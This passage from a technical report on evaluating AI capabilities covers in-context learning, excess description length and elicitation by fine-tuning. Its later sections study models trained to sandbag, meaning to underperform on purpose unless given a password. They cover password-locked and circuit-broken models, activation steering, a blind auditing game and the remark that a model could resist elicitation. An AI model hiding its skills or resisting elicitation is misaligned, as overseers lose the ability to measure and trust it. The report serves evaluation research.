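The material mostly taught the models words and sentence patterns, and without it they could barely produce any Kalamang. Neither study found that the models learned to translate by reading grammar rules, although the first results had suggested they did. The books may be part of the reason. Shaw and colleagues repeated the experiment with Kanuri, a language of Central Africa. A linguist who didn't know Kanuri, working from a dictionary and a grammar, did about as well as GPT-4.1 did with a dictionary and the translated sentences. Both studies used models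 from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may learn more from the explanations.

### Telling the two apart

An evaluator can test what the examples are doing by changing them in four ways.

| Change | If the examples only locate the task | If the examples teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Add more examples | The score jumps after the first few and then levels off | The score keeps rising as the examples cover more of the task |
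| Give random labels | The score hardly changes | The score falls to about chance |
| Swap the labels consistently | The model keeps giving the true labels | The model gives the swapped labels |
| Use a task the model can't have met | The score stays near chance | The score rises above chance |

None of these changes is enough by itself to tell whether the examples taught the skill. A score can level off because the prompt has become too long, as in *AdapShot*, or because the model has learned all there is to learn. A lower score after wrong labels shows that the model uses the labels, but it may already have had the skill. Codex, for instance, wrote worse code after buggy examples even though it could write better code. The evaluator should look for any prompt without examples that gets a good score. If there is one, the model didn't need to be taught the skill.

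A new task is the strongest test, but an entirely new one is hard to make. *Rashid* (2026) describes a method that enciphers a well-known language so that the model can't have seen any of the words. However, the enciphered language keeps the grammar of the original, and a model may be relying on that. The method also can't imitate a language whose grammar is unlike that of any widely used language.

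### The ability to learn and the ability learned

Gemini can't translate Kalamang, but it can learn to translate it badly from a book. This describes the Kalamang results more accurately than saying that Gemini can translate the language. The linguist also couldn't have translated anything before reading the book.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) almost completely separates what a model learned in training from what it learns from its prompt. The researchers trained a transformer only on artificial sequences, with no human language, and then prompted it with long passages of real text. They measured the average number of bits it needed to encode each byte of what came next. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits. After a million bytes, about the length of one or two long novels, the trained model needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. It had a general ability to find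 patterns from its training, but it learned whatever it knew of each language from the prompt.

A claim about a model's ability should therefore specify whether it means what the model already knows or what it can learn from the prompt. An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone with a dangerous task should put the relevant textbook in the prompt if the user could easily get it, because the test should measure what the model can do with the book. An evaluator testing what the model knows should leave the book out. The two scores can also change separately. The Kalamang grammar is published, so a future model might be pretrained on it and translate well without being given the book, while being no better than Gemini at learning a new language from the prompt.

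## Whether a small amount of fine-tuning brings out a skill or teaches it

Suppose two models both fail a task when given a plain prompt, but one has the skill and the other doesn't. An evaluator fine-tunes each model on solved examples, and both scores rise, perhaps to the same level. The evaluator can't tell from the starting scores or the improvement which model already had the skill, but might be able to tell from how much training each one needed.

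### Whether the tuned model is the same model

Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model because its weights have changed, so its success at a task is only indirect evidence of what the original model can do. They think this evidence is good when the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training, and they suggest that the computation needed could measure how hard a skill is to bring out. They add that a little fine-tuning may be easier than searching for a prompt that works.

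Treating any change to the weights as making a new model has an odd result. A model with a soft prompt counts as the same model because its weights are unchanged, even though a single vector in that prompt can hold more than 12,000 bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) improved a model's mathematics with a 208-bit change to its weights, and the changed model counts as a new one.

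Calling a model the same model before and after fine-tuning wouldn't tell us much about whether it already had the skill. Someone who takes swimming lessons is the same person afterwards, but we don't conclude that they could swim before. We would want to know how much they learned from the lessons.

### Counting what a model takes from its training data

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this in bits. They start from the loss, which is the usual measure of how badly a model predicted an answer:

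loss = −log₂ P(correct answer)

A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 1/16 has a loss of 4 bits, and one that gives it 87% has a loss of 0.2 bits. The loss is also roughly the length of the shortest message that would tell the answer to someone who has the model's predictions, because a good code uses short messages for likely answers and longer ones for unlikely answers.

The evaluator goes through the training examples in order. For each one, the evaluator records the model's loss, then trains the model on the example and moves on to the next. Information theorists call this prequential coding, a contraction of "predictive sequential". Only the first pass through the data counts toward the sum, though training may continue for several more. Excess description length, or EDL, is then

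EDL = (sum of the losses, each recorded just before training on that example) − n × (final model's average loss on held-out test items)

where n is the number of training examples.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model, the same questions and an agreed way to train. Only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, and both train their copies on it. The copies are still identical, so they can use the improved model to code the second answer, and so on. By the end Bob has the fully trained model, although Alice never sent him any weights. The total length of her messages is the sum in the formula. Sending n new answers using the trained model would take n times its test loss. The difference between these two lengths is the part of her message that made the model better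 at new questions.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 4 bits and finish with 0.2 after 1,000 examples. One model's loss is 4 on the first example, 1 on the second and 0.2 from then on, so its EDL is 3.8 + 0.8 = 4.6 bits. The other model's loss falls evenly over all 1,000 examples, so it averages 1.9 bits above the final loss, and the EDL is about 1,900 bits. A test before and after training would give the same results for both models, but the second absorbed about 400 times as much information.

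The models also differ in how the EDL per example changes with the size of the training set. This table gives it for the same two models, with training stopped at different points:

| Training examples | Loss falls at once | Loss falls evenly over 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 100 | 0.046 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0046 bits | 1.9 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.00046 bits | 0.19 bits |

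Donoway and colleagues expect this pattern in general. The EDL per example falls from the start when training brings out a latent skill, but it can rise before it falls when training teaches a new one. A low EDL suggests a latent skill only if the model has also improved a lot. In the table, the second model has absorbed only 0.2 bits in total after 10 examples, less than the first, because it has hardly learned anything.

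Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average, as long as no training step is expected to make the model worse on new data. A single measurement can come out slightly negative by chance. They also prove that EDL approaches an older measure, surplus description length, if data is unlimited and training finds the best model available. Surplus description length subtracts the lowest loss any model of that type could reach, which evaluators usually don't know. EDL uses the loss the model actually reached, so an evaluator can compute it from ordinary training records.

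None of these theorems says that a low EDL implies a latent skill. That link rests on simplified examples and on experiments.

### Noise, clues, rare questions and formats

If the correct answers are coin flips, Alice needs 1,000 bits to send 1,000 of them and would need another 1,000 bits to send 1,000 new ones, so the EDL is zero. A model might memorize every training answer, but the EDL doesn't count this because it wouldn't help the model with new questions.

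A single example can also give a model a lot of information. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example may be enough to show which kind the user wants. Suppose a learner is choosing among 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them gives "yes" to a certain question. If the answer is "yes", the learner has found the rule and gained 10 bits of information from a single word. But a yes/no answer can't convey more than one bit on average, so Donoway and colleagues can't be right to suggest that a label with little uncertainty of its own can carry many bits about the rule on average. A learner with sensible probabilities will seldom see an answer as surprising as the "yes" in this example.

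A model could learn a new skill that applies only to rare questions with almost no effect on its EDL. For example, learning a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of questions lowers its average loss by only 0.01 bits. An evaluator worried about one dangerous skill should therefore compute EDL only on questions that require that skill.

Some tasks have many parts, and a model can't do well until it has seen most of them. If there are 100 parts and each example covers one at random, it takes about 520 examples on average to cover them all. According to Donoway and colleagues, examples become more valuable as the model nears full coverage, which is one reason the EDL per example can rise during teaching.

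Format can also cause the opposite error, making a model seem to have a latent skill that it lacks. If every training answer begins with "The answer is", a model learns the phrase almost immediately, which makes the loss drop quickly. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

### Bits and parameters in real models

*Bits That Count* (Donoway et al., 2026) found that bringing out a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. A few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large share of a model's best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. The models were versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple stories.

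Two controls make the result more convincing. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should. When they taught models a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, before measuring EDL on the target task, that task showed the pattern of a latent skill, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is better evidence than a comparison between tasks that seem familiar or unfamiliar, because the researchers changed what the model knew and saw the measure change with it.

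An evaluator can also count how many parameters the training has to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the model before fine-tuning and the same model with all its weights fine-tuned. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The results followed an S-shaped logistic curve across model families, sizes and kinds of task. If the curve is a function of the logarithm of the number of parameters, and passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, it would give about 81% at 1,000 and 5% at one.

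Fine-tuning often uses a low-rank adapter to reduce the number of trained parameters. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix, and training changes only the thin ones. For a model with 8 billion parameters, even the smallest adapter of this kind has about 3 million trainable parameters. Morris and colleagues reached the 13 parameters in their title by fixing all the matrices in advance, some from the model's own weights and some at random, and training only a few numbers that control how they combine. These 13 numbers change weights throughout the network.

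Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems. Training 13 parameters raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, exactly enough to store the text "Work it out, step by step." A method for solving word problems would hardly fit, so most of the skill must have been in the model already. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

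Part of the gain may come from the test setup. The paper also lists another team's score of 88.2% for the same untrained model on the same benchmark, and compared with that score, training 13 parameters can't have added much. The evidence from harder problems is stronger. After training on difficult mathematics, the model with 13 trained parameters averaged 50.1% on six benchmarks, against 40.3% before training and 55.2% after fine-tuning all 7.6 billion parameters, which is about two-thirds of the full gain. A version of Qwen built for mathematics recovered less than a third of its full gain with 196 trained parameters.

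A change of style can matter a lot. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recovered 35% of reinforcement learning's gain on competition problems by making a base model begin every answer with the word "Alright".

### Facts that a model half knows

Facts are a cleaner test than skills, because nobody can work out an arbitrary code number from general knowledge. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 pairs of symptoms and their identifiers from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical catalogue. The identifier for ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251.

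Before training, they asked the model for each identifier 50 times with random sampling. They counted a fact as latent if at least one of the 50 answers was right. At temperature zero, the model got 2.8% of the identifiers right before training, and after 20 passes through the training data it had learned 71.9%. It learned latent facts after 2.9 passes on average and the others after 11.4. Facts that the model got right in at least 10% of the samples took about one pass.

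Facts about common terms might be both more likely to be latent and easier to learn, so Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how often the terms and identifiers appear in the medical literature. At any point in training, a latent fact was still about 2.6 times as likely to be learned next as one that wasn't latent.

They also fine-tuned the model on 400 pairs from a catalogue of gene functions and tested it on 379 other pairs that it had got wrong before. It got 5.8% of these right at some point during the training, more often when the fact was latent. The training pairs didn't contain the identifiers it got right, so the model probably knew them already. Training on the 400 pairs could bring out only a few other facts, and the model had to learn the rest one at a time.

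Latent facts were about four times quicker to learn, a much smaller difference than the factors of 100 or more in the experiments on skills. The cutoff for calling a fact latent is also a choice, and an evaluator would find more latent facts with 500 samples than with 50.

### Training on a single example

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one mathematics problem raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

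Training on nearly any one of the problems helped to some extent. The exceptions were problems the model almost never solved, since reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if no attempt earns a reward. Training on a problem from one branch of mathematics often improved the model's results in other branches, and one problem raised its score on a set of non-mathematical questions from 48.0% to 55.8%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem can improve reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology.

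One of the problems that worked well was to find the speed of the wind on a sail. The model already did all the important steps correctly and usually failed only on the final cube root. The answer key gave 12.8, but the true value is closer to 12.7, which the model gave in 57.8% of its attempts before this training. The model gave 12.8 in about one attempt in 16, so in Alice and Bob's terms, the answer was worth 4 bits. Choosing this problem out of 1,209 could add about 10 more. Fourteen bits are too few to teach algebra, geometry and number theory.

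Wang and colleagues also trained the model with no reward, only encouraging it to spread its probabilities over more possible next tokens. This raised its score by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the gain from the best single example. The training contained no information about which answers were right, so it couldn't have taught the model to solve the problems. The researchers think much of the improvement in some runs, and in training on the full set, came from fixing the format of the answers.

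But training on one example can still take a lot of computation, which is the measure Harding and Sharadin suggest. At every step, the model made 1,024 attempts at the same problem, and training ran for well over a thousand steps. Within the first 100 steps, it was solving that problem almost every time, but its score on other problems kept rising long afterwards.

A learner can also gain a skill through practice, with hardly any information from outside. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and games against itself, and became better than any human player. Its untrained network did not already know how to play. So when a model does its own practising, the fact that it needed only a few bits of training data doesn't prove that the skill was latent. A limit on the number of trained parameters avoids this problem because it caps how much information training can add to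 the model, whatever its source.

Supervised training on small sets of written solutions gives similar results. Morris and colleagues report that Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) found about a thousand examples to be enough for reasoning training. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* used only 29 solutions, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Training on them recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved slightly or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of such solutions.

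The researchers also got large gains from the large model with an adapter that had only 0.03% as many trainable parameters, which is evidence against the explanation that the large model had more room to learn. They conclude that reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models. Larger models may instead learn faster, as a mathematician can learn a technique from a single worked proof when a schoolchild can't, even if the technique is new to both.

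### Training without the answers

Researchers can try to tell whether fine-tuning brings out a skill or teaches it by withholding the correct answers. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the Alignment Forum, fine-tuned models in rounds, using the model's own predictions, made logically consistent with one another, as examples for the next round. With about 2,000 examples, this achieved 91% to 99% of the gain from fine-tuning on correct answers. This training can't supply answers the model has no way of producing, so nearly all of that gain looks like elicitation.

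With about 30,000 examples the result no longer held, because training on correct answers kept improving the model more than training without them. The extra improvement may come from what the correct answers taught, or from latent knowledge that the other method failed to bring out. This test measures the gap between two kinds of training, so it doesn't depend on deciding how many bits or parameters count as few.

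Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* warns against drawing broad conclusions from small datasets. A few samples can change a model substantially, but the gains don't always carry over to harder abilities.

### Where the measures run out

EDL depends on the training method, as Donoway and colleagues prove. If an evaluator trains too cautiously, the loss will fall slowly even if the skill is latent, and EDL will be high. A high EDL may therefore reflect a poor method rather than a missing skill. A low EDL after a big improvement is better evidence, because it shows that a small amount of information was enough. Evaluators should try several methods and report the lowest EDL, just as they report the highest score to measure a model's best-case ability.

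Parameter counts have the same problem. With 13 trained parameters, Morris and colleagues' model reached 91% by reinforcement learning but only 83% by supervised training on written solutions. They attribute the gap to the many irrelevant details in a written solution, such as its wording, all of which supervised training pushes the model to reproduce. In reinforcement learning, each attempt earns only a pass or a fail, which is at most one bit. An evaluator who had tried only supervised training would have thought the skill much harder to reach. The count also depends on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as comparable Qwen models.

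A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained almost nothing from fine-tuning on 29 written solutions, while another of the same size doubled its score after reinforcement learning on one problem. These results don't contradict each other, because the second model had been built for mathematics. But they do show that we can't conclude small models lack the skill just because one method using little training data fails. The two kinds of training can't yet be compared in bits, because Donoway and colleagues have worked out EDL only for supervised fine-tuning.

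Nobody has agreed on a threshold either. Donoway and colleagues come closest. They find that an adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning when it has to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for a latent skill, and more than about 1 bit for a new one. They attribute the difference to the larger amount of information that a new skill requires, but leave open the thresholds' exact values and theoretical basis. A skill that falls between the two could belong to either group. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) fine-tunes small models on varying amounts of data and uses the results to predict whether larger ones, trained with up to four times as much computation, would have a skill without fine-tuning. The predictions were accurate in some cases. This method treats the amount of fine-tuning a model needs as a measure of how close it is to having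 the skill.

Distance also better describes skills that a model assembles from parts. Petrov, Torr and Bibi's small transformer could sort digits and add one to each, and a trained prefix got it to do one after the other. Whether it could already do the combined task depends partly on what we mean by "could". Similarly, a model might have learned the times tables and addition but never have combined them to do long multiplication. A few hundred characters of explanation would be enough for a person with the same knowledge, and might be enough for the model.

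This bears on the invented model from the start of the report, which reached 97% on three-digit multiplication after fine-tuning on 200 solved examples. Each answer provides at most about 20 bits of information, even if the model starts with no information about which product is right. The 200 answers together provide up to about 4,000 bits, equivalent to 500 characters of text, which is easily enough to describe the method. The examples could therefore have taught the model the last step it was missing.

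An evaluator concerned with misuse may not need to know whether fine-tuning brought out a skill or taught it. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources could bring out a latent skill with little data and computation, and the same is true of a skill the model lacks only for want of one easily trained step. The distinction matters much more to an evaluator who wants to attribute the original failure to unwillingness, because a model that was missing a step couldn't have succeeded, however little training it took to supply it. The evaluator can't use the measures to distinguish this model from one that was holding back without knowing in advance which skills it has, as researchers do when they train a model to hide one.

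## Tests on models trained to hide a skill

To test how well elicitation methods work, researchers train a model to do a task well under one condition, such as a password in the prompt, and badly otherwise. The password contains no information about the task, so researchers know the skill is in the model. An elicitation method that doesn't bring out the skill without the password has failed.

### Password-locked models

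In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

Under one definition, a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt gets the model to show it, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, the prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not include a French dictionary. A model trained to show a skill only when given a password therefore has that skill even if nobody guesses the password. Evaluators who know the model's score with the password can compare it with the score each method reaches without it.

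Fine-tuning on a single good solution often restored most of the skill in programming and mathematics, but MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long solution is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorize. With four options, a correct letter gives at most 2 bits of information, so four examples give the model at most 8 bits.

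Examples from one subject also restored the skill in others. When a model had both its programming and mathematics skills locked, 512 examples from one subject raised its score on the other. This worked even when each subject had its own password, though the results on MMLU varied by subject.

Poor examples were a bigger obstacle. When trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama but stayed below the scores they reached with the password, however many examples they got. An evaluator looking for a skill that no available person or model has would face the same problem. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to mark answers, also often worked, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a right answer to reward.

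### Steering the model's activations

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning with activation steering. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. Steering changes some of them while the model runs, without changing the weights. Researchers usually record the activations when the model behaves well and when it behaves badly, and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple of the difference to the activations in new runs.

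Hofstätter and colleagues also tested circuit-broken models, a harder kind of locked model with further training that disrupts its activations when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in these tests prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked on code generation.

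Le and colleagues then showed that steering had failed partly because of how researchers did it. Their method, reference-grafting, measures how far the activations lie along the steering direction and sets that value to what it is when the model answers honestly. In one small Qwen model, the value was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value reached roughly 31, about 61% of the way, and then rose steeply. Adding 40 to the locked value would raise it only to 12, and setting it to zero would also leave it below that threshold.

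They report the share of the hidden performance that each method restored:

Recovery = (score after the intervention − locked score) / (password score − locked score)

On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, average recovery on multiple-choice science questions ranged from 94% to 101% with grafting and from 90% to 103% with fine-tuning. The standard deviation across repeated runs was at most 5 points for grafting and 10 for fine-tuning. On the largest model, grafting recovered 94 ± 5%, fine-tuning 100 ± 0%, and setting the value to zero only 6 ± 9%. Adding random noise to the weights, which had shown some promise on other models, never recovered more than 3%.

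Grafting needs recordings of the model behaving honestly, which here means recordings made with the password. Two to five pairs were enough, but an evaluator who has the password doesn't need steering. A version that worked without the password recovered only about 28% in one test.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, avoid this requirement by calculating the change from the correct answers to a few questions. With 40 questions, their method raised average accuracy on six locked models from 5% to 85%, against 88% for fine-tuning and 92% for the unlocked models. (Some of the six had a trained lock, and the others simply had a prompt telling them to fail.)

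A steering vector, like a prompt, can contain an answer. On one locked model, a vector calculated from a single question made the model choose that question's answer letter on 65 of 100 new questions. A variant that fitted the 40 training questions more closely scored 92% on them but only 61% on new questions. Tests of steering therefore need held-out questions as much as tests of prompt optimization do.

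### Where fine-tuning recovers little

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tested locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game* and got a very different ranking. This table gives accuracy, with the spread over five runs for the methods that change the weights or activations:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
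|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator writes the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 ± 2.8% | 15.5 ± 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.1 ± 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning a low-rank adapter | 39.2 ± 11.9% | 21.5 ± 11.0% | 55.2 ± 5.2% | 34.0 ± 10.6% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 ± 17.1% | 17.8 ± 4.2% | 58.4 ± 2.3% | 29.4 ± 10.7% |
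| Training a few selected attention heads | 52.3 ± 1.0% | 51.6 ± 1.7% | 57.1 ± 3.2% | 39.2 ± 5.8% |

The last method, which the paper introduces, adjusts the attention heads whose links to related heads weaken most when the model hides its skill. On the password-locked models, putting five examples in the prompt beat ordinary fine-tuning by 19 to 34 points. Fine-tuning did better on the circuit-broken models, which are supposed to be harder.

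The number of training examples probably explains much of the disagreement with Le and colleagues. Niyigaba and colleagues used four examples in their main comparison, on models that a prompt told to fail, and they don't give the number for the locked models. *Activation Flow* varied the number on three models with a trained lock. Here the spread is the standard error over different random choices of examples:

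| Model | Locked | Fine-tuned on 4 examples | On 10 | On 40 | With password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 77 ± 5% | 95 ± 1% | 95 ± 2% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 57 ± 7% | 82 ± 3% | 91 ± 1% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 20 ± 2% | 30 ± 8% | 70 ± 23% | 91% |

An evaluator who used ten examples would conclude that fine-tuning works on the Qwen model and mostly fails on the Mistral one. The result for 40 examples averages only two sets. Its standard error of 23 points means that one set brought Mistral to about 47% and the other to about 93%, so the choice of examples alone could decide whether the model seems to have the skill.

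The type of model seems to matter as well. The eleven models on which Le and colleagues found fine-tuning so effective did not include a Mistral. Greenblatt and colleagues used a Mistral for MMLU, the one task that needed hundreds of examples, although they attributed the large number to the multiple-choice format. Mistral models may need more examples, but three experiments with different locks and training settings are not enough to be sure.

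The methods also get different amounts of help, since grafting uses recordings made with the password and fine-tuning gets only questions and answers. The test format can change the ranking too. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, Le and colleagues' grafting recovered 89% of the hidden performance when they scored only the model's preferred answer letter, but 35% when they let the model write freely and counted only coherent text. A locked model that picks the right letter and then writes nonsense has recovered its skill for a multiple-choice test, but not for most other purposes.

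### A blind test

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose unless the prompt contained a trigger. Another team had to find the underperforming models without knowing how many there were or how the first team had trained them.

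Using transcripts, prompts and probes of the models' activations, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. They tried solved examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses. These often helped the honest models as much as they helped Cedar, a locked model that underperformed on a wide range of tasks. The team also estimated a 95% chance that Yew was hiding a skill, but Yew was a copy of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that did nothing. They had expected it to perform better than the smaller model they were using as a reference.

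In a second phase, the team could also fine-tune the models, and they judged two of the five correctly. One of these was Cedar, which was hiding a skill. Training it on one correct demonstration raised its scores sharply, and the team raised their estimate of the probability that it was hiding a skill from 25% to 96%.

But the training raised honest models' scores too. One honest model gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions. Several models approached 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves from the demonstration. Since training can teach a model the answers, a higher score afterward isn't by itself evidence of hiding.

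The other locked model, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. The team ran out of time to train it on those, so they trained it on reasoning and programming questions and checked whether its hacking improved. It didn't, and they lowered their estimate of the probability that Oak was hiding a skill from 93% to 49%, which made their verdict wrong. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, and its score rose by 35 points. The trigger alone raised the score by only 13 points, so the training may also have taught Oak some new skill.

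Greenblatt and colleagues found that examples from one subject unlock other subjects, and the same was true of Cedar. Oak is different because its lock covered only one kind of task, so training on other tasks had nothing to unlock.

### What a failed attempt is worth

A failed attempt to elicit a skill is stronger evidence that the model lacks it when the method usually finds skills that are there. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have a hidden skill or lack it. If the method finds hidden skills 95% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the skill from 50% to about 5%. If it finds them 30% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to about 41%. Researchers can use locked models to estimate how often a method finds hidden skills, at least for the kinds of lock they can build.

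Trying several methods helps less if they all fail on the same models. On the circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built, grafting recovered −11% (it made the model slightly worse), and neither fine-tuning nor setting the value to zero recovered more than 19%. With the password, these models still scored within 4 points of the normal model. An evaluator without the password would have seen several methods fail and would have been wrong to conclude that the models lacked the skill.

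A method can also fail because of a detail of its setup, such as which layer it changes. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, propose that early layers of a locked model write a signal to underperform, and a later layer reads it and determines the answer. Changing the signal works only between those two points, since an earlier change gets overwritten and a later one comes after the answer is set. At the right layer, a single change restored the skill in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. No single layer worked on circuit-broken models, but they still had the skill, since it came back when the researchers replayed the activations that the password produces.

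A failed search is therefore too weak to show that the model can't do the task. A more accurate report would give the methods, the number of examples and runs, and the methods' success rates on locked models similar to the one tested.

### Whether a locked skill is like a latent one

A password lock is a fairly simple rule that training has added to the model, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that ordinary models may hide skills for more complicated reasons. Training had also made their models good at the task whenever the password was present, so the skill may have been unusually easy to bring out. They think their results are less informative about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate ones.

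One experiment tested part of this worry with a small transformer that applied simple functions to strings of digits. Restoring the skill took two to four times as many examples when the lock had been there from the start of training as when it was added afterwards, but the number was still small. Locks added afterwards can be fragile. In two of the four main tasks, fine-tuning a locked model on the weak model's answers slightly raised its accuracy, even though it already imitated those answers.

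Deliberate ways of hiding a skill can have little in common. Le and colleagues found that the steering direction for a password-locked model was nearly perpendicular to the one for a model prompted to fail. Steering the password-locked model with the prompted model's direction recovered almost none of the hidden skill. Within one kind of lock, the subject mattered much less, and a direction calculated from school science questions recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. If two kinds of deliberate hiding differ this much, there is little reason to expect accidental hiding to resemble either.

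Taylor and colleagues add that a model could also resist elicitation by training.

A locked model has also practised the whole skill, because training rewarded good answers whenever the password was present, while an ordinary model may have learned only the parts and never combined them. Eliciting a complete skill should usually be easier than getting a model to assemble one. A method that fails on locked models is therefore a poor choice for ordinary ones, but one that succeeds may still miss a skill that no one deliberately hid.

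## Repeated attempts and how often a model must succeed

An evaluator can also ask the model again without changing the prompt, weights or activations. At any temperature above zero its answers vary, so a model that fails once may succeed on the tenth or hundredth attempt. Whether such a success shows an ability depends on how many attempts are reasonable and how anyone would find the right answer among the wrong ones.

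### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over the problems. Chen and colleagues used it to score Codex. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The number of attempts can greatly change a model's chance of solving a problem. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved three HumanEval problems in a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts, it is almost certain to solve the first two and has a 39% chance of solving the third.

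Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from samples. They draw n samples per problem, where n is at least k, count the correct ones, c, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. Suppose one sample in five is correct and k is 2. Four of the ten possible pairs include the correct sample, so the estimate is 40%. Putting the observed 20% into the first formula would give 36%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

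The estimator is unbiased, but it can be far off for a single hard problem. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem. If none is correct, the estimate is zero. But a model with a 1.5% success rate on a problem would fail 200 times in a row about 5% of the time, even though it would solve the problem within 100 attempts 78% of the time.

### Capping the attempts and correcting for guesses

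A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. If the success rate per attempt is above zero, pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, approaches 1 as k grows. Even Harding and Sharadin's UNIFORM program, which picks every token at random, would count as able to write a working compiler by this measure. A claim that a model can do something in k attempts therefore needs a limit on k.

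The cap should depend on how easy the answer is to guess. Someone who guesses blindly among 30 possible answers will hit the right one within 100 attempts 97% of the time. If the chance of a lucky guess is g, guessing alone gives

1 − (1 − g)^k

If there are 30 possible answers, an evaluator can allow only three attempts to keep the chance of guessing correctly at random below 10%. Three-digit multiplication has far more possible answers, so the same limit allows about 100,000 attempts. But a model may be able to narrow down the answers before guessing. If it can work out the first two digits and the last digit of a six-digit product, only 1,000 candidates remain, and it will find the right one within 100 attempts almost 10% of the time.

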